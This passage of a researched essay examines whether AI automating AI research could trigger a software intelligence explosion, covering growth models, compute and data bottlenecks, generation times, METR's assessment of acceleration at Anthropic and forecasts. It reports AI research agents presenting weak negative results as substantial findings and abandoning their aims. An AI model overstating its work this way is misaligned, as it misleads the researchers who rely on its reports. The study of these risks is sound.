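Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates AI research and people don't prevent it. Chan and colleagues also think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not stop such an explosion. The two conclusions are not independent, because Eth and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, are among Chan's co-authors.

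Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects that the standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. On that view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and proposes a model that separates two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it is able to do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

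In this model efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). An explosion requires both of these quantities to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal the familiar λ/β. If only efficiency improved, a huge supply of cheap AI labour would be held up until people finished the remaining tasks. If only capability improved, the company would have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. When σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, halving the share of tasks left to people raises the maximum possible research output almost sixfold, so the capability condition is fairly easy to meet if automation advances quickly.

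Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on measurements of how quickly the tasks that AI can complete are getting longer. The estimate for efficiency returns is only 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

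The 49% figure depends on the model being right and leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold, so it is not a forecast. It is close to 50% mostly because an efficiency estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold. But Tadepalli's model does show that an explosion can happen even if people always keep some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

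### How far and how fast it might go

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when AI first automates all AI research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with what the leading AI systems now gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. These gains would come after AI was already good enough to replace its own developers, so an r slightly below 1 does little to ease the worry that people would have too little time to find and correct an AI's faults.

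If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The total gain would then depend on how far software could improve before r fell. Forethought doubts that the limit lies just above human level. One reason is that developers will probably train an AI of that level with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

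Davidson and Houlden simulated the size and speed of an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They based the limits on software improvement on interviews in which people guessed at ways to make AI more efficient than the brain and how much each might help. Replying to a reader on LessWrong, the interviewer called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the simulation should have used a much wider range, with more weight on really dramatic explosions. A wider range could also put more weight on limits that software would reach early. So the size of an explosion is even less certain than whether one would begin.

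In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a similar threshold with a different model. In this model, AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement helps later research more than it makes the next improvement harder. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing that balance, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold. If AI has only just crossed it, progress may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. The amplification can also end once the remaining discoveries become hard enough, though a major new idea might restart it.

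Burtsev also applies the model to several companies that learn from one another. An improvement at one company can raise productivity at a second, whose discoveries then help the first. If the companies learn enough from one another, the industry can cross the threshold even if no company would have done so alone. Such an explosion could happen without one project pulling far ahead, and a regulator who measured each company separately could miss it.

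## What could slow or stop the acceleration

Besides researchers, AI research needs chips to run experiments, data to train on, and time for training runs to finish. Running more copies of an AI researcher provides none of these. The basic growth model, in which progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find but leaves out these other needs. A shortage of one of them might prevent an explosion, or only slow it or end it early.

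### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a company multiplies its research workforce by a hundred but keeps the same chips. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully and designing smaller ones. If they are complements, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips to become free. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs cars and drivers.

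*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers what happens if AI fully automates research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of humans could have started an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

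If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires r multiplied by labour's share of research spending to exceed 1. With r at 1.39, labour's share would have to be above 72%, and the real share is probably much lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If that is roughly labour's share, r would have to exceed about 3. A limited supply of chips could therefore prevent an explosion even if labour can partly replace them.

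To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their baseline estimate, from 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they replaced the amount of computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning experiments about as large as the company's biggest training runs. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments have to be combined in fixed proportions.

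The two answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it became cheaper, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment of that size rose relative to a researcher's pay. Measured by the price of these experiments, computing took a growing share of budgets even as it became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't easily do without it.

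So much depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The baseline estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way. Both are co-authors of Cunningham's later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

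Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. If AI researchers could learn as much from smaller and smaller experiments, they could run more and more of them on the same chips. More efficient software alone would not help in the frontier version of the model, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore prevent an explosion outright, but nobody yet knows whether it would.

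### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips might also reduce the value of new discoveries. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even when the team added published estimates for improvements it had not tested, the total for small models was below a factor of 100.

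Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The team compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. The team extrapolates that it would be 352 times as efficient at the computing budgets of 2023. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. Measured in doublings of efficiency, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct.

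Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from a few discoveries that companies could benefit from fully only once they had grown large enough. Estimates of r depend on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results of Gundlach's team as a gain of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, roughly the rate Tadepalli assumes, r would be about 0.5 at the slower pace and just over 1 at the faster one.

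An extreme case shows how scale could break the loop. Let C be an AI's capability, T the computing power used to train it, and A its algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. In this formula, better algorithms can make up for missing chips only until A equals T, whereas many models assume that capability depends on A × T, so better algorithms always can. If T is 100, raising A from 25 to 100 raises C from 2,500 to 10,000. Raising A again to 400 leaves C at 10,000, because its limit is T². Doubling the chips at that point would raise C to 40,000.

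If T stays fixed, better algorithms stop producing better AI researchers once A reaches T. An explosion could still begin if A started far below T, but it would end at T² however high r was. A forecaster might miss this limit because algorithms appear to contribute as much as chips while A and T grow together.

The real relationship is probably less extreme. The team's largest models had only about 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation far beyond the experiments. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out later advances in reinforcement learning and reasoning. Today's stock of chips is already enormous, so a new design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM could improve AI immediately, without more chips. Researchers might have trouble recognising such a design, though, because a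 method that works very well at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

The stock of chips would eventually grow, because more capable AI earns its owners more money, which buys more chips, which help to train more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a model of such loops by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the version that Cunningham's team derives, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. Progress from a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but would accelerate if economic loops added 0.4. Companies need years to build chip factories and data centres, so a shortage of chips might delay an explosion but not prevent it.

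### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful training examples for an AI that is better than they are. Developers already have a partial solution in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed.

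AI research suits this method well because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology suits it less because laboratory experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the whole economy. The loop can continue if only the narrow abilities improve, so AI could become extremely good at research on algorithms while improving slowly at medicine or management.

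A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it. How reassuring this is depends on which abilities improve. Hacking might be one of the skills that improve quickly, because a program can check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If people have to do some part of every research project, they could hold up any number of AI researchers. Tadepalli's model gives a ceiling on how much research a company could do with unlimited AI labour. If people keep a share h of the tasks, the ceiling, as a multiple of what they could do without AI, is:

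(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well tasks can replace one another, not how well labour and chips can. If σ is 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, and if people keep a tenth of them, research can grow to at most ten times its previous level. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. A permanent human share of tasks would therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration, but perhaps not a very large one-time increase in speed.

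The ceiling keeps rising if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share shrinks by combining the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete with the spread of task lengths in a set of software and research problems. By this estimate, each doubling of the length AI can handle removes about 60% of the work left to people. In Tadepalli's simulations, slow automation was the only obstacle to an explosion in 7% of cases, while slow growth in efficiency was the only obstacle in 37%. But the calculation assumes that only length makes a task hard. If a short decision about which idea to pursue requires judgement that AI lacks, the method will count it as automated too early.

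Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also consider work that resists automation and find, according to Chan and colleagues, that an explosion could in principle still occur if AI took over software and hardware research quickly enough. Neither model shows which tasks will remain hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues say the data needed to determine this do not yet exist.

Even if AI never needed human help, it might improve only some parts of its own software. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes the first process a hundred times more efficient and leaves the second alone, the computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further work on the first process then adds almost nothing, and the spurt ends unless AI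 learns to improve the second. Similarly, a process that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double it.

### Work that has to happen in order

More workers can't speed up a project whose steps depend on one another. If ten experiments each take a week and each depends on the result of the last, a million researchers need ten weeks, the same as one. Philip Trammell applies this idea to AI in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite his work when they warn that the usual growth models may fail for extremely large workforces. In those models, infinite labour produces infinite progress in a finite time, but some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware runs at a limited speed.

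If experiments always took the same time, research would have a top speed, and growth would slow as ideas became harder to find. But better software can make experiments faster, which would raise that top speed. The most important experiment to speed up is the training run for a new model, which can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving a model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability sooner, but they say no one knows how far either approach can go.

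### How long each generation takes

The time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build is its generation time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that most models of an explosion neglect it. He begins with a simpler point. Progress can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any particular date, so growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. His main example is:

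dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises with A. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. If dA/dt were A² instead, A would become infinite after half a unit of time.

To tell the two kinds of growth apart, Ord adds up the time A takes for each small step upwards. If the total time to reach infinity is finite, growth is singular. The steps get quicker with both A² and A log A, but only with A² do they get quicker fast enough for the total to be finite. Something like A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord admits that researchers duplicating one another's work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily rule this out.

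Generation time makes this kind of growth much more likely. The equations above assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to finish a better AI before that AI can help build the next one, so ability rises in steps.

Suppose each generation takes exactly three months and adds A² to the current value of A, which starts at 1. The continuous equation with the same rule becomes infinite after three months. In steps, the result is:

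| Months | Continuous model | Three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | infinite | 2 |
| 6 | – | 6 |
| 9 | – | 42 |
| 12 | – | 1,806 |

Because the generation time is fixed, A cannot become infinite in a finite period, since only a finite number of generations fit into it and each adds a finite amount. Progress is still fast. A grows 1,806-fold in a year and would pass three million one generation later, but only because each generation multiplies A by a larger factor than the last. If every generation doubled A, growth would stay at 16-fold a year instead of accelerating.

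Singular growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If generations took two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. If the second, third and fourth generations instead took a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and growth would not be singular. When infinitely many generations do fit into a finite time, the improvements can be small and even shrinking, as long as their sum is unlimited.

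Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects only limited gains from this if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines can take decades. In the explosion he finds plausible, AI first speeds up its own development, and generation times fall. If they fell from a year to three months, and each generation doubled A, annual growth would rise from twofold to sixteenfold. If three months were the minimum, growth would then continue at that rate until it approached some limit on ability. A minimum generation time would shorten the period of acceleration but not prevent it.

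Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for dA/dt. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, and both are about 1.39 when λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If λ and β are both halved, however, the ratio is still about 1.39 but Ord's exponent falls to about 1.20.

Ord also warns that a period of acceleration can't show whether growth is singular. If an AI's ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between failures could rise to infinity, but only because the AI had reached 100% reliability on that type of task. Other AIs might still be able to do much harder tasks.

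### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these obstacles to argue against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this claim extraordinary and says its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually end rapid growth. He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only roughly linear gains in ability.

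The best reply is that ideas do become harder to find, but r already measures this difficulty against the growth of an AI workforce. So the difficulty alone does not show that progress would slow down.

Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither measure is obviously the right one for intelligence, so linear gains on one of them are weak evidence that progress must be slow.

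Physical limits and minimum generation times rule out infinite growth, but an explosion could stop far short of infinity and still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year. To show that self-sustaining acceleration won't happen, a sceptic needs a stronger constraint, such as an r below 1, experiments that need more chips however clever the researchers are, or a share of human work that stops shrinking. Thorstad is right that defenders have not ruled these out, but nobody has shown that any of them holds. Even an r below 1 or a fixed share of human work could allow a dangerously fast burst of progress first.

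## What measurements show about acceleration so far

AI companies already use AI in their own research, so the feedback loop should be measurable. Cunningham and colleagues estimated its strength from the few available figures. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They conclude that the loop is still too weak to make acceleration self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

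The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a model's ability as a single score, which Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. One point is a small step. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, the model it replaced.

### A threshold of 15% per point

The strength of the loop is the product of three factors:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It resembles r, but research effort here includes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1.
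- The research response is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. Nobody has measured it directly.
- The payoff from efficiency is how much AI's score rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points. They inferred this from how models' scores rise with training computing power, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power.

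Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

1 × research response × 6.5 > 1

The research response therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

Suppose AI gains one point for some outside reason, such as a delivery of new chips, and this raises research effort by 15%. Efficiency eventually rises by 15% too, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. That point leads to about one more, and so on. If research effort rose by only 9%, the first point would lead to slightly less than 0.6 of a point, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. So a loop below the threshold could still roughly double the pace of progress, but it could not keep raising that pace without outside help.

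### The estimate of 9%

To estimate the real response, Cunningham and colleagues started in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it made them less so. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the response per point is:

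ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and their labour is only one part of research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for the experiment to run. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain at Anthropic was twofold, the response was only about 4% per point.

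On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period that began when AI hardly helped, and the response has probably risen since. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is the company's own figure, and the share may still be small if it started near zero, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have made the change unless it thought the models were useful.

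The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If effort still triples every year, the slowest rate would raise the threshold to about 42% per point, and the fastest would lower it to about 7%, which is below the estimated response. But the fastest rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. The computing power used in training has grown four- or fivefold a year. Combined with that growth, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency should have raised the best ECI score by about 25 points a year, and a threefold gain by about 17. In a data insight of September 2026, Epoch AI put the actual rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

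Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be limited to tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. But Cunningham and colleagues think that an AI with these narrow strengths, while trying to raise benchmark scores, might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and that its other abilities could then catch up quickly.

### Trends in ability

An accelerating loop should eventually make AI's abilities grow faster. One way to check is to track the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024.

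That is a large acceleration, but AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates are before coding agents were widely used. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. If those methods explain it, human researchers can speed up progress without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so an acceleration is weak evidence of such a loop. The gap between the two estimates for time horizons also shows how much the measured size of an acceleration depends on the data and on where the analyst places the break.

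Time horizons have since become less useful, just when they would matter most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. If later models improved much faster, the chart could not show it. Even before that, METR's Joel Becker told reporters that staff were "increasingly nervous" about their published measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. Also, when an AI succeeds at half of its day-long tasks, someone still has to check which ones it got right.

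The ECI has a higher ceiling. Among public models, its slope has been fairly steady since 2024, with one possible exception. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's graph that the score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the new trend begins with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump.

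### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, collaborated on or led more than 90%, and did none of it with full autonomy.

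Mint and Raj report in *AI is now building AI* that the share Claude led was below 1% in February. Chan and colleagues date that starting point to March, but the rise is extremely steep either way.

The index is Anthropic's measure of its own work, and the company used Claude to rate Claude's role in it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project, the index will overstate how much Claude does. Some of the sudden rise may also come from the scale, since a modest improvement could move many tasks from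 just below level 4 to just above it.

The index doesn't measure speed either. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

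Anthropic also estimated the speed-up in a risk report published in August, calling it significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR later calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

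### METR's investigation

By then METR had sent staff to investigate inside Anthropic. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and is the best outside evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic, though it gave them free use of its models.

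METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR suggests that the difference arose because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

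The acceleration is easier to see when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from public models alone. Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump no longer explains the results.

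METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration, and is confident that training computing power did not start to grow faster, which answers Todd's worry for the period as a whole. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of AI's contribution comes from helping human researchers, who remain in control, and that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

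Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public risk report of August to have understated the acceleration overall.

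The pace of progress can double without acceleration having become self-sustaining. A loop well below the threshold can double it in Cunningham's model, and Anthropic also kept adding staff and chips throughout. Polls of the company's staff provide another rough check. Those who used its most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled between the two polls, the response would exceed the threshold of 15% per point only if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic gains that much in about two months. So if the polls were three or four months apart, the response was below the threshold even if staff judged their productivity correctly, which they probably did not.

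METR's result is stronger evidence against another reassuring claim. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity uplift, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that progress would double once AI made researchers' work about five times as fast. The pace of progress has since roughly doubled, while staff report a twelvefold productivity gain that is probably inflated. That fits Redwood Research's guess much better than Anthropic's estimate, although the measures of productivity differ slightly and AI was not the only cause.

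### Tests of AI as a researcher

A large gain from assistance could level off if AI never learned to do the parts of research that people now do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how close AI was to doing those parts. They took two papers that were not yet public, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave an AI agent the central question of each, and asked each paper's authors to grade the answer. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

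The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found that they failed, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but they added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had much the same result.

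Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who took part, had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would bring years of slow change, though the failures they report are specific and they have published the reviews. The larger limitation is that the test measures whether AI can replace a research team, and a company's research can speed up a great deal before AI can do that. The models were also less capable than those Anthropic was using internally by October.

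More money would not necessarily have helped. METR let agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers also compete. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns on human work diminished much more slowly. The agents seemed to have used up the easy discoveries.

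Results from the companies are mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made better decisions than its human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page system card. OpenAI also tests its models on real debugging problems from its research, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the results count against the idea that every benchmark gain makes AI a better researcher. They are harder to reconcile with METR's finding, unless most of the acceleration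 comes from the engineering that AI already does well.

### What would show that AI had crossed the threshold

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment inside a company. It could randomly assign research teams to two models a point or two apart on the ECI and compare how much useful research each team completed. Lines of code would be a poor measure, since AI can write a lot of code that adds little. On Cunningham's figures, a gain of more than 15% per point would put the company over the threshold. The gain would have to be in total research output, including the experiments that teams wait for. The company would also need to know how fast its algorithms were improving, because the threshold depends on that rate.

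Trends could also show that the loop is driving acceleration, but only if analysts accounted for growing inputs. If growth in algorithmic efficiency kept accelerating while staff and chips stayed level, the loop would have to be the cause. No company holds its inputs level, so analysts would need to know how much each one spends on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. As an easier substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

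The acceleration would also have to continue. A single jump, or a doubling of the pace that then held steady, would be consistent with a loop below the threshold. Above the threshold, with inputs held constant, each equal gain in ability would take less time than the last. To show that the pattern extended beyond coding and mathematics, researchers would need to find it in work that a program can't grade, for example by repeating Kirgis's test with each new generation of models. They would also need access to unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026 and was using them internally before the public had seen any.

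## When superintelligence might arrive, and whether policy could delay it

Forecasts for when advanced AI will arrive range from 2028 to the next century. Much of that range comes from forecasters answering different questions, and some of it comes from whether they expect governments to step in.

### The forecasts

The earliest dates come from current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI set itself a target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his odds in May, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives a range from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

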